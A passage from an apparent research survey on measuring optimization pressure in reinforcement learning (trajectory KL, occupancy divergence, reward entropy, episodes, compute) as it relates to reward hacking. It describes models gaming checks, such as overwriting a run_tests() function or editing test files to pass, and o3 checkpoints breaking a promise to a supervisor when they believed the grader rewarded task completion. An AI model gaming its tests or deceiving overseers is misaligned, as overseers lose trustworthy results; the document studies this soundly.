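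The per-token average can therefore hide the complete reversal of a decision, but the total KL over a trajectory limits how much the frequency of any behaviour can change. If we sort trajectories into those that edit the test and those that don't, and compare only the share in each group, the KL can only fall. Trajectory KL is therefore never smaller than the two-outcome KL of any behaviour we might check. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that no behaviour's frequency can have changed by more than the square root of half the trajectory KL. At 0.02 nats, that limit is 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, which an agent that drifts by 0.01 nats per token reaches after 200 tokens, the limit is 100 percentage points, so any change is possible.

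The total KL divergence includes harmless drift, which obscures the changes that matter. By the log(1/p) rule for reaching 100%, an exploit that the initial policy tries once in a million attempts can become universal with as little as 13.8 nats of divergence, however long the task is. A policy with a total of 200 nats could therefore be exploiting in every attempt, or not at all.

### Comparing situations as well as actions

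Small changes in action can also lead an agent into very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy monitors blood glucose and administers insulin. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy trained on this proxy can give only slightly less insulin than the initial policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

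To capture this, they compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions that it meets when it acts in its environment:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × average of Σ_t γ^t · 1[the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t]

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is roughly the share of its time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. A policy's average reward is the average of the reward function over μ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward, whatever the reward function is.

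Laidlaw and colleagues also use occupancy measures to define a reasonable proxy. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is a positive value r over the states and actions that the initial policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the initial policy. This definition considers only how much true reward the policy earns, so it would also cover a policy that did the intended task badly without exploiting anything.

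From the definition they derive a lower bound on the true reward. Measure the gain in each reward in units of its standard deviation under the initial policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. To compute it, divide the trained policy's occupancy of each state and action by the initial policy's, average this ratio over what the trained policy does, and subtract 1. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error. Under the initial policy the error has variance 1 − r², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a shift of a given χ² can raise the error's average.

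With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square-root term is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later derived the worst-case true reward for a given correlation. Their formula subtracts the square of the proxy gain from χ², which raises the guarantee in the first example from 0.25 to 0.28.

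χ² grows much faster than KL when a policy does things the initial policy almost never did, because χ² depends on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities and KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio. For the decision to edit the test, taken on its own, KL is 4.5 and χ² is 97.

### Why a penalty on actions gives no guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no comparable guarantee exists for penalties based on action distributions. Their theorem covers every f-divergence, including KL and χ², averaged over steps and transformed by any increasing function. For each such penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy gets a higher penalized score than the initial policy but earns less true reward.

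The construction has a good state that the agent leaves with a small probability at every step and can never re-enter. The proxy reward is wrongly higher in the bad state that comes next, but it agrees with the true reward in other parts of the environment, which keeps their overall correlation positive. Suppose the initial policy leaves the good state 1% of the time at each step and the trained policy leaves 2% of the time. The average stay falls from 100 steps to 50, yet the KL at each of those steps is only 0.0039 nats. If leaving is ten times rarer under both policies and the task is ten times longer, the agent loses the same share of its time in the good state with about a tenth of the KL per step.

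The total KL over the stay remains just under 0.2 nats in both versions. This construction therefore depends on averaging the KL over steps, and a strong enough penalty on the sum would block it. The proof picks the environment after fixing the penalty, so it rules out a universal guarantee, but a well-tuned penalty on actions could still work in a given environment.

### The five environments

The team then trained policies on flawed proxies in five environments:

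- **Traffic.** A few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The proxy includes average speed and the true reward is based on commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars block a motorway on-ramp, which speeds up the motorway and strands everyone on the ramp.
- **Pandemic.** A policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose.** This is the insulin simulator described above.
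- **Chatbot.** A small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward, as in the 2022 experiments.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants on a grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants look watered.

The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

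| Environment | Initial policy | No penalty | Action KL | State-action occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the policy did worse than the initial one in all five environments. In the glucose simulator, a penalty on action KL prevented a disastrous result but left the patient slightly worse off than under the initial policy. A χ² penalty on occupancy measures brought the result close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. Most of that improvement came from switching to occupancy measures, since occupancy KL also reached −48.9, while χ² on action distributions reached only −74.8. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato environment,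 with occupancy KL reaching 6.86 and occupancy χ² reaching 9.17.

Liu and colleagues object that the original method was tuned by looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't do. The objection is fair, but every penalty in the table had the same advantage, so the tuning affects the absolute levels more than the ranking. Summing KL over steps would not have helped the action penalty, because with a fixed horizon, changing from an average to a sum only rescales the coefficient, and the original tuning had already searched over coefficients. A likelier explanation for the glucose result is that action KL counts random variation in the doses the same as a steady cut, although only the steady cut moves the patient's glucose.

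These results concern penalties, so applying them to measurement is an inference. A good penalty has to grow quickly in harmful directions, but that doesn't ensure that it gives equal values to equal optimization pressure, as a good measure must. Laidlaw and colleagues did not plot true reward against occupancy divergence for several training methods to see whether the curves coincide. However, the glucose result shows that two policies can be similarly close to the initial policy in their actions but have very different effects, which is a problem for any measure based only on actions.

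### When do the two divergences differ?

For a chatbot that gives single replies, action and occupancy divergence are the same. The prompt is the only state, and the whole reply is the only action. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the ratio of their occupancies is the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the reply. The last column of the table therefore needed no separate experiment for the chatbot.

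Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL divergences also match token by token, apart from a constant factor, if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Ordinary text generation meets both conditions, because the state is the text so far. They expect the two to differ once developers train models on multi-turn conversations or with tools.

Whether they part depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools returned. The tools' probabilities then cancel just as they do in trajectory KL, and the match survives even when tools respond at random:

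occupancy KL = average of Σ_t γ^t · KL at token t

This is a discounted sum of the same per-token terms and has the same weakness. If we weight all 20,000 tokens of the coding agent's attempt equally instead of discounting them, the wordier commentary gives an occupancy KL of about 100 nats, while the reversed decision gives 2.25 nats if it comes halfway through.

The two measures can give different results when the state describes the environment but not how the agent got there. A patient's glucose level is one such state, and a code repository's contents and test results are another. Many different transcripts lead to the same repository, so the wordier commentary adds nothing to the divergence over states if it doesn't change what the agent does. An edited test file still adds to it. But someone has to choose what the state includes, and if it includes the source files but not the test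 files, the edit adds nothing either.

### Very rare behaviour with very large rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even the total KL of a trajectory can approach zero while the proxy reward grows without limit, if the reward is *heavy-tailed*. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that an attempt by the initial policy scores above t eventually exceeds every exponentially shrinking function of t. If such a reward also has a finite mean under the initial policy, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL below the limit.

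The proof constructs a new policy by raising the total probability of attempts that score above t from F(t) to c/t, for some constant c, and scaling down the probability of all other attempts. Each of the attempts made more likely scores more than t, so the average score rises by at least about c. The KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases.

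If the tail is F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, then at t = 1,000 the policy produces extreme scores in 1% of attempts, which raises the average reward by about 15 at a KL of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it produces them in one attempt out of 100,000. The average reward still rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same change would give a KL of about 10 nats however large t was.

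Kwa and colleagues extend the result to policies that act over many steps, on two conditions. The same action in the same state must always lead to the same next state, and the return must depend only on the final state. A model that writes text and receives a score for the whole text meets both conditions. An agent whose tools respond at random fails the first, because no policy can make a lucky search result more likely. The argument should still work for such an agent if the extreme scores come from its own actions.

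If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't move far at a tiny KL, so these policies end up no better than the initial one even though their proxy scores rise sharply. A tiny KL can also hide a large increase in the chance of rare damage. If an agent's chance of deleting a production database rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the deletion becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the KL is only 0.00008 nats.

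How much this matters in practice depends on the rewards. The team tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written sequences with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of attempts would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They did not search every possible input, so the tail may be heavier at higher scores.

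The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never produce them. Kwa and colleagues think KL and reward would more likely both grow. They prove that if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of true quality, and replies that exploit the reward model tend to be worse in other ways.

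The theorem doesn't apply to pass-or-fail rewards. If no attempt can score more than 1, behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 attempts can add at most 0.00001 to the average. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can't have raised its average reward by more than about 0.012. Many agents train on pass-or-fail rewards, so the heavy-tail problem mainly concerns agents whose score has no upper limit, such as one that trades for profit. Capping the score would remove the problem, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

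Kwa and colleagues point out that moving from actions to occupancy measures doesn't help here because the weakness is in KL itself. Chi-squared divergence helps if the proxy's variance under the initial policy is finite. In the example with F(t) = 1/t³, χ² rises from about 100,000 at t = 1,000 to 100 million at t = 1,000,000.

### What KL predicts well

There is good evidence that KL tracks at least one effect of training, which is how much a model forgets. A model that learns a new task often gets worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict this loss for both reinforcement learning and supervised training on examples. For most of their tests, they used a small network that had learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognize items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how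 much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

A quadratic function of KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both kinds of training. The best measure of how much the network's weights changed explained 58%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL explained 71%.

These figures are for *forward* KL, which averages the log-ratio over what the initial policy does, whereas the overoptimization curve uses *reverse* KL, which averages over what the trained policy does. The two can differ a lot. In the earlier example of an agent that almost stops calling a tool, reverse KL is 0.36 nats and forward KL is 2.15. Forward KL grows quickly when a model stops doing something it used to do, which is presumably why it tracks forgetting well. But on the digits task, reverse KL did nearly as well, explaining 93%.

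In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. They also used forward KL, estimated from 100 examples, and its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. One model moved 70.6 nats after reinforcement learning on the puzzles and forgot nothing, while another moved only 3.0 nats after supervised training on general knowledge and lost 14 percentage points on other tasks.

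Part of the disagreement may come from pooling different tasks. KL varied widely by task, reaching 1,255 nats on the puzzles but at most 61 on instruction following. Chen and colleagues report separate results for two of their models on each of the three tasks. In all six cases, reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and forgot the least. But between two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six cases. KL separates methods that forget a lot from those that forget little, but it is less reliable for finer comparisons.

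Forgetting is also a different problem from overoptimization. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the initial policy among those that always pass. Suppose the initial coding agent passes the tests by an honest repair in 2% of attempts and by editing the tests in 1%. The nearest policy that always passes keeps this two-to-one ratio, so it edits the tests in a third of its attempts. It is 3.5 nats from the initial policy, while a policy that always makes an honest repair is 3.9 nats away. Staying close to the initial policy may protect what the model already knew, but in this example it favors a policy that sometimes edits the tests over one that never does.

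### Occupancy divergence as a horizontal axis

Replacing action KL with occupancy KL would not make optimization methods comparable. The two are identical for single replies, so the gap Gao and colleagues found in 2022 between best-of-n and reinforcement learning would be unchanged. Chi-squared divergence differs from KL even for single replies, but Laidlaw and colleagues tested it only as a penalty, so we don't yet know whether it would make methods comparable.

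Occupancy divergence has an advantage for tasks of different lengths, provided that the states describe the environment, because it compares shares of time, which don't grow just because an agent takes more steps. Over full transcripts, this advantage disappears and χ² becomes too large to be useful. When the trajectory KL is 200 nats, the χ² between the two distributions of transcripts is at least e^200 − 1, or nearly 10^87. Even when the states describe the environment, a more detailed description gives a larger divergence. A fair comparison between a browsing agent and a coding agent would need equally detailed descriptions, and there is no agreed way to decide when they are equally detailed.

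The formula for occupancy divergence uses neither reward, so the measure is as independent of the outcome as KL is. A poor choice of states can remove this independence. If the state description records little besides whether the agent edited the tests, the divergence mostly measures how often the agent hacks, and the claim that hacking rises with optimization pressure becomes true by construction.

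The biggest practical difficulty is measurement. Action KL can be computed from the probabilities that two models give to the same tokens, but no similar formula gives how often a policy produces a particular repository state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from. An ideal discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies, which can be used to compute either divergence. Training the discriminator requires samples from both policies, and new samples each time the trained policy changes.

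Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original method had too few training updates to estimate the ratio well. When they trained it more thoroughly, the resulting policies spent less time in states that the initial policy never visits. The true ratio is infinite in such states, and a finite sample can't distinguish a state that the initial policy never reaches from one that it reaches very rarely. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Four of their five test environments were simulators with compact states, and the fifth was a chatbot. The ratio would be harder to estimate from the long transcripts of tool-using agents, because almost every transcript is unique. A discriminator could also learn to separate the policies by a phrase that one of them uses often, rather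 than by what they did.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) reports a small experiment in which some policies barely overlapped. It trained a half-billion-parameter model to play Wordle and used one policy's recorded games to estimate how other policies would score, reweighting each game by how much more or less likely the other policy was to produce it. The effective sample size is roughly the share of games that still count after reweighting, and in large samples it is about 1/(1 + χ²). The estimate was accurate for a policy that had drifted harmlessly. The effective sample size was 0.00 for every confirmed reward hacker evaluated this way, but it was only 0.03 for the policy with the largest honest improvement, which is also too low for a reliable estimate. The collapse therefore showed that a policy had changed a lot, but not whether the change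 was bad. The experiment used a single random seed, and the hackers learned by imitating a scripted exploiter after seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning had failed.

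## Can pressure be counted in training steps or episodes?

The simplest alternative to measuring how far a policy has moved is to count its training episodes or its training *steps*, which are weight updates that each use a batch of episodes. Training software already logs both counts, and neither requires a frozen copy of the initial model, a discriminator or a decision about what counts as a state. Neither depends on episode length, so a coding agent's 20,000-token attempt and a chatbot's 200-token answer each count as one episode.

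Most graphs of reward hacking have training steps on the horizontal axis. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, for example, plots rates of hacking and of broader misalignment against steps in a reinforcement learning run. This works well for describing one run, but using steps to measure optimization pressure also assumes that a hundred steps in one run push the policy about as hard as a hundred steps in another.

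### The information in a pass-or-fail reward

A principled argument for counting episodes is that when an attempt ends in a single verdict of pass or fail, the reward can supply only a small amount of information, however long the attempt was. Supervised training on text, by contrast, supplies information at every token. Thinking Machines made this argument in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

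The limit is the *entropy* of the reward, which is the average surprise of the verdict. If attempts pass with probability p, a pass carries log₂(1/p) bits and a failure carries log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits, so the average is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Success rate | Bits per episode, at most | Bits in 10,000 episodes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 4,690 |
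| 1% | 0.081 | 808 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 114 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 episodes contain about ten passes. Each pass carries 10 bits and each failure 0.0014, so the ten passes account for 100 of the 114 bits. The formula is symmetrical, so a policy that passes 99.9% of the time also gets at most 114 bits, mostly from its rare failures. The same number of episodes can therefore supply 88 times as much information in one run as in another, and the amount per episode changes within a run as the success rate rises.

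Thinking Machines used the maximum of one bit per attempt to estimate how many weights reinforcement learning needs. Their runs on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA for their 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights, which should be more than enough to store that many bits, and in their experiments training it worked as well as training every weight. By the same calculation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits in 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each.

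### How much can a few bits change?

If we repeat a training run with every random choice fixed, including task order and token sampling, and the tools respond the same way to the same calls, only a different sequence of rewards can lead to a different final policy. An entropy of 114 bits therefore limits training to selecting among roughly 2^114 policies, or 2 × 10^34.

The entropy doesn't limit how different those policies are. A single bit is enough to select between a policy that always repairs the code and one that always edits the tests. The *learning rate*, a setting that scales the change in the weights after each batch, also affects how far the policy moves, but doubling it adds no information.

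Agents also get some information through their tools. Suppose an agent looks up a fact in a software manual, repeats it in its own tokens and passes the task. Training then makes that repetition more likely, and the agent may eventually produce the fact without looking it up. The fact may take far more bits to encode than the reward, which carries at most one.

A useful update can be very small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The run had about 90,000 episodes, or over 400 for each bit in the final update. The 13 numbers only scale fixed changes derived from the model's own weights, so the 208 bits are useless without what the model had already learned. In *Non-vacuous Generalization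 Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compressed what models had learned through larger updates by a factor of nearly 15,000 and kept 84 to 97% of the performance.

Behaviour can change a lot even when the reward carries no information about the task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained *checkpoints* (saved versions) of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and rewarded attempts at arithmetic problems by coin flip. Twelve checkpoints came from *mid-training*, a stage that follows the main pretraining and uses a smaller, curated set of texts. The most responsive of these came from early in the stage. Its accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 percentage points across eight runs of 500 steps each, and four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The least responsive lost 11.8 points on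 average. Mao and colleagues suggest that the prompt still draws out relevant skills, and that some sequences of random updates happen to strengthen them.

These runs are a problem for any count of steps or episodes. Under coin-flip rewards, no behaviour scores better on average than any other, so there is no pressure towards higher proxy reward. But 500 steps of random rewards would still count as 500 steps of pressure. Adding up the entropy of the rewards is even worse. Random rewards would then count as the most pressure, because a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, the maximum for a binary reward.

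In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of mid-training, on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. They did this 16 times, with 500 updates each time. When the attempts came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The number of steps, the attempts and the rewards were identical, so the difference must have come from the starting policy.

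### Do long episodes count for less?

The limit of one bit per episode seems severe when episodes are long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates that an episode of more than 10,000 tokens supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest agent tasks, which may take a million tokens per episode, the figure is below one bit per million tokens. By comparison, learning to predict the next token of ordinary text supplies up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 later.

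These are ceilings, as the same essay points out, and a model may not learn everything available. Partial credit could raise the ceiling, since a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but according to the essay, a model probably could not extract more than a few useful bits.

Reinforcement learning has produced very capable agents on long tasks, even though the reward provides very few bits per token. The most likely reason is that those bits are about success at the task, while most of the information in a text has little to do with any particular task. A model that learns to predict a worked solution also has to learn the solution's wording and layout and the author's habits. Morris and colleagues explain that over many attempts, the features that matter for reward stay correlated with it, while the rest average out. When they trained only 13 parameters, reinforcement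 learning reached 91% and supervised training reached 83%.

The explanation also depends on the initial policy. A pretrained model can already do most of what a task requires, so a few bits of information from the reward may be enough to make it do so reliably. But if the model almost never succeeds, the reward provides almost no information, and more training steps help very little.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, so one reward on a 20,000-token attempt changes the probabilities of a hundred times as many tokens as one on a 200-token reply. Low information per token therefore doesn't show that a long episode exerts little pressure. Some of the changes push towards higher reward and the rest are noise. Counting episodes doesn't distinguish between them or account for the extra compute that long episodes need.

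### A coding environment where hacking takes about 100 steps

*Steering RL Training* describes an environment in which a small open model, Qwen3-4B, reliably learns to hack without any encouragement. The tasks are medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can write its own version, which replaces the real one and can approve any code.

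Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. Each training step used 256 attempts, so at first this happened about once every four steps. After 80 to 100 steps, or 20,000 to 26,000 attempts, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run.

After training ended at 200 steps, the model hacked in 79% of attempts on evaluation problems that used other names for the test function. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still wrote its own tests. By the two-outcome formula, a rise from 0.09% to the combined 93% requires 6.3 nats, so the trajectory KL on these problems must be at least about that large. When the same model was trained instead for 200 steps in an environment without the loophole, it hacked in about 0% of attempts.

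In other environments, hacking takes much longer to appear. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack on a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. The figure of 80 to 100 steps therefore applies to one environment and one set of training settings.

### How much does hacking onset vary?

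Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied this variation across 325 training runs with over 19.3 million attempts, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. All but 20 of the runs used the run_tests() loophole. In those 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could pass by hard-coding the answers to them. The runs covered 33 *recipes*, each a combination of the initial policy, the tasks and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per task.

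Their main measure is hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the flaw. The same initial policy reached onset at very different steps when they changed only the order of the tasks, the learning rate or the number of attempts per task. Onset came earlier with more attempts per task, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack that training can then reinforce. Putting the easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orderings did.

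According to Deng and colleagues, Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found that the initial hacking rate helps to predict onset. In their own runs, however, a policy with a higher initial rate sometimes took substantially longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with the larger model and repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by 23.5% on average. For the recipe that put the most hack-prone problems last, they differed by 44.5%.

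Because onset varies so much, they built a simulator to predict it before training. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. They used ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model to estimate how each batch of outcomes shifts those probabilities, including on other problems. They then used the simulator to predict the median onset for the eight recipes with the larger model. The average error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85, compared with only 0.67 when they used five real runs of each recipe as the prediction.

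The 11.3% average error slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy. On one of the eight recipes, which had a learning rate less than half that of the others, both the simulator and the five real runs had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches the threshold, so the typical run with this recipe probably never reached it. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9%. The zero error also suggests that lowering the learning rate was enough to postpone onset beyond the end of training.

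The team then used the simulator to choose four promising task orders and tested them in real training. On average, the policy trained for 96.6% more steps before hacking took over than it did under four ordinary orders of the same problems. It also solved 4.7% more problems honestly before that point.

Steps could still be a valid measure of pressure despite these results if each step applies the same pressure in every recipe and some recipes tolerate more of it before hacking starts. This is implausible for the learning rate, since a lower rate makes each update smaller. It is a real possibility for the order of the tasks, since training might push just as hard but towards honest solutions. Plotting the hacking rate against several candidate measures could help test this. If the recipes differ only in how hard each step pushes, their curves should line up when plotted against a good measure.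 They clearly don't line up when plotted against steps, but Deng and colleagues report onset only in steps, so we don't know whether KL would do better.

Counting in steps can rank two recipes in the opposite order from counting in episodes. In these experiments, a step uses 256 episodes with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, and 1,024 with 64 attempts at each. If onset came at step 100 in the smaller setup and step 50 in the larger one, the larger setup would reach it in half as many steps but twice as many episodes.

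The onset step also depends on the definition of hacking. *Steering RL Training* says a run has hacked once hacks outnumber correct solutions, so a batch with 30% hacks and 20% correct solutions would meet that definition but not the 50% threshold in *SimHack*. Deng and colleagues also count correct solutions with weakened tests as hacks, while *Steering RL Training* puts them in a separate category.

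### Position in a run as the only axis

Outsiders often don't even know how many steps a commercial model was trained for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The study's horizontal axis is the order of the checkpoints, from early to late.

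The team wanted to know how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; the other version reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

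The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Similar tests with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, showed the same trend when averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, showed much less change. The growth was strong and nearly steady on short Python tasks and the promise task, but results were mixed on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

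The order of the checkpoints is enough to show that the dependence on the grader grew during this run. It can't show whether the growth sped up or levelled off, because the spacing between the checkpoints is unknown. It also can't be used to compare o3 with another model, since a late checkpoint in one run may have had fewer episodes, smaller updates or easier tasks than an early checkpoint in another.

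### Episodes as a horizontal axis

Counting episodes uses neither the proxy nor the gold reward, so it is as independent of the outcome as a measure can be. An episode count is also the easiest measure to record, but researchers still have to decide which episodes to include. For example, one intervention in *Steering RL Training* removes suspected hacks before each update, so the model generates those attempts but never learns from them.

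GRPO learns nothing from a group of episodes that all receive the same reward. Suppose a policy succeeds 0.1% of the time on every task and attempts each task 16 times. Then 98.4% of the groups contain no success. Out of 10,000 episodes in 625 groups, only about ten groups, or 160 episodes, change the policy, and even those won't all exert the same selection pressure.

Counting steps or episodes doesn't make training methods comparable either. Zhu and colleagues trained small updates in two ways, by direct reinforcement learning and by *distillation*, in which a stronger model supplies feedback on every token. After the same number of steps on mathematics problems, distillation had produced about 10% more reward.

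Best-of-n has no training steps. It does use episodes, or attempts, but there is no fixed exchange rate between its attempts and those of reinforcement learning. In the LeetCode environment, the initial policy tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. If that rate held on every problem and the scoring preferred hacks to everything else, best-of-n would need about 3,000 attempts per problem to select a hack 93% of the time. Reinforcement learning used 51,200 attempts in total, after which one attempt per problem was enough. Best-of-n would therefore need about a seventeenth as many attempts as reinforcement learning for a single problem, but almost 60 times as many for a thousand problems.

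An episode count doesn't grow with the number of tokens, so it avoids the worst problem with trajectory KL on long tasks. But long tasks are often harder, and a policy that rarely succeeds gets much less information from each episode. After the same number of episodes, a policy trained on a short task may therefore have been trained heavily, while one trained on a long task has hardly begun to learn.

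## Can pressure be measured in compute?

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that training uses. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, or in GPU-hours, hours of running time on one chip. Compute reflects differences in episode length that an episode count leaves out. A 20,000-token agent run takes about a hundred times as much calculation as a 200-token answer, but each counts as one episode.

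### What training spends compute on

Reinforcement learning uses compute in three main ways: the model generates attempts, the environment responds and grades them, and the training software calculates how to change the weights. For agents, generating attempts usually uses the most. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and generating attempts took about 95% of the running time. With up to 30 turns per attempt and eight attempts per task, each task needed about 240 calls to the model.

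Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 200-token answer therefore takes about 3 trillion operations and a 20,000-token agent run about 320 trillion, but each ends in one reward. Attention to earlier text adds more operations per token as the context gets longer.

*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 to 86% of the tokens its agents processed were text the model read, such as tool responses and its own history. Suppose an attempt has 50 turns and each adds 400 tokens. The software processes 510,000 tokens if it rereads the whole history at every turn, but only 20,000 if it stores its intermediate results. The trajectory, reward and weight update are the same in both cases, so compute can change 25-fold while the pressure stays the same.

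Running the environment can take a lot of compute too. In the coding tasks that *Sandman* (2026) describes, each attempt runs in its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the software project, and the tests run in another. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) includes this compute in a formula. If the model has N parameters, the agent interacts with the environment E times, and running the environment for each interaction takes as much compute as running a model with N_e parameters, the total compute is proportional to (N + N_e)E.

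GPU-hours also include time when chips sit idle, which a count of FLOPs leaves out. In a coding task that *Heddle* (2026) profiles, the slowest attempt took over four times as long as the median one, and many chips sat idle until it finished.

### How performance grows with compute

The best-known law for language models comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

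R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R₀ is the success rate before training.
- A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with unlimited compute.
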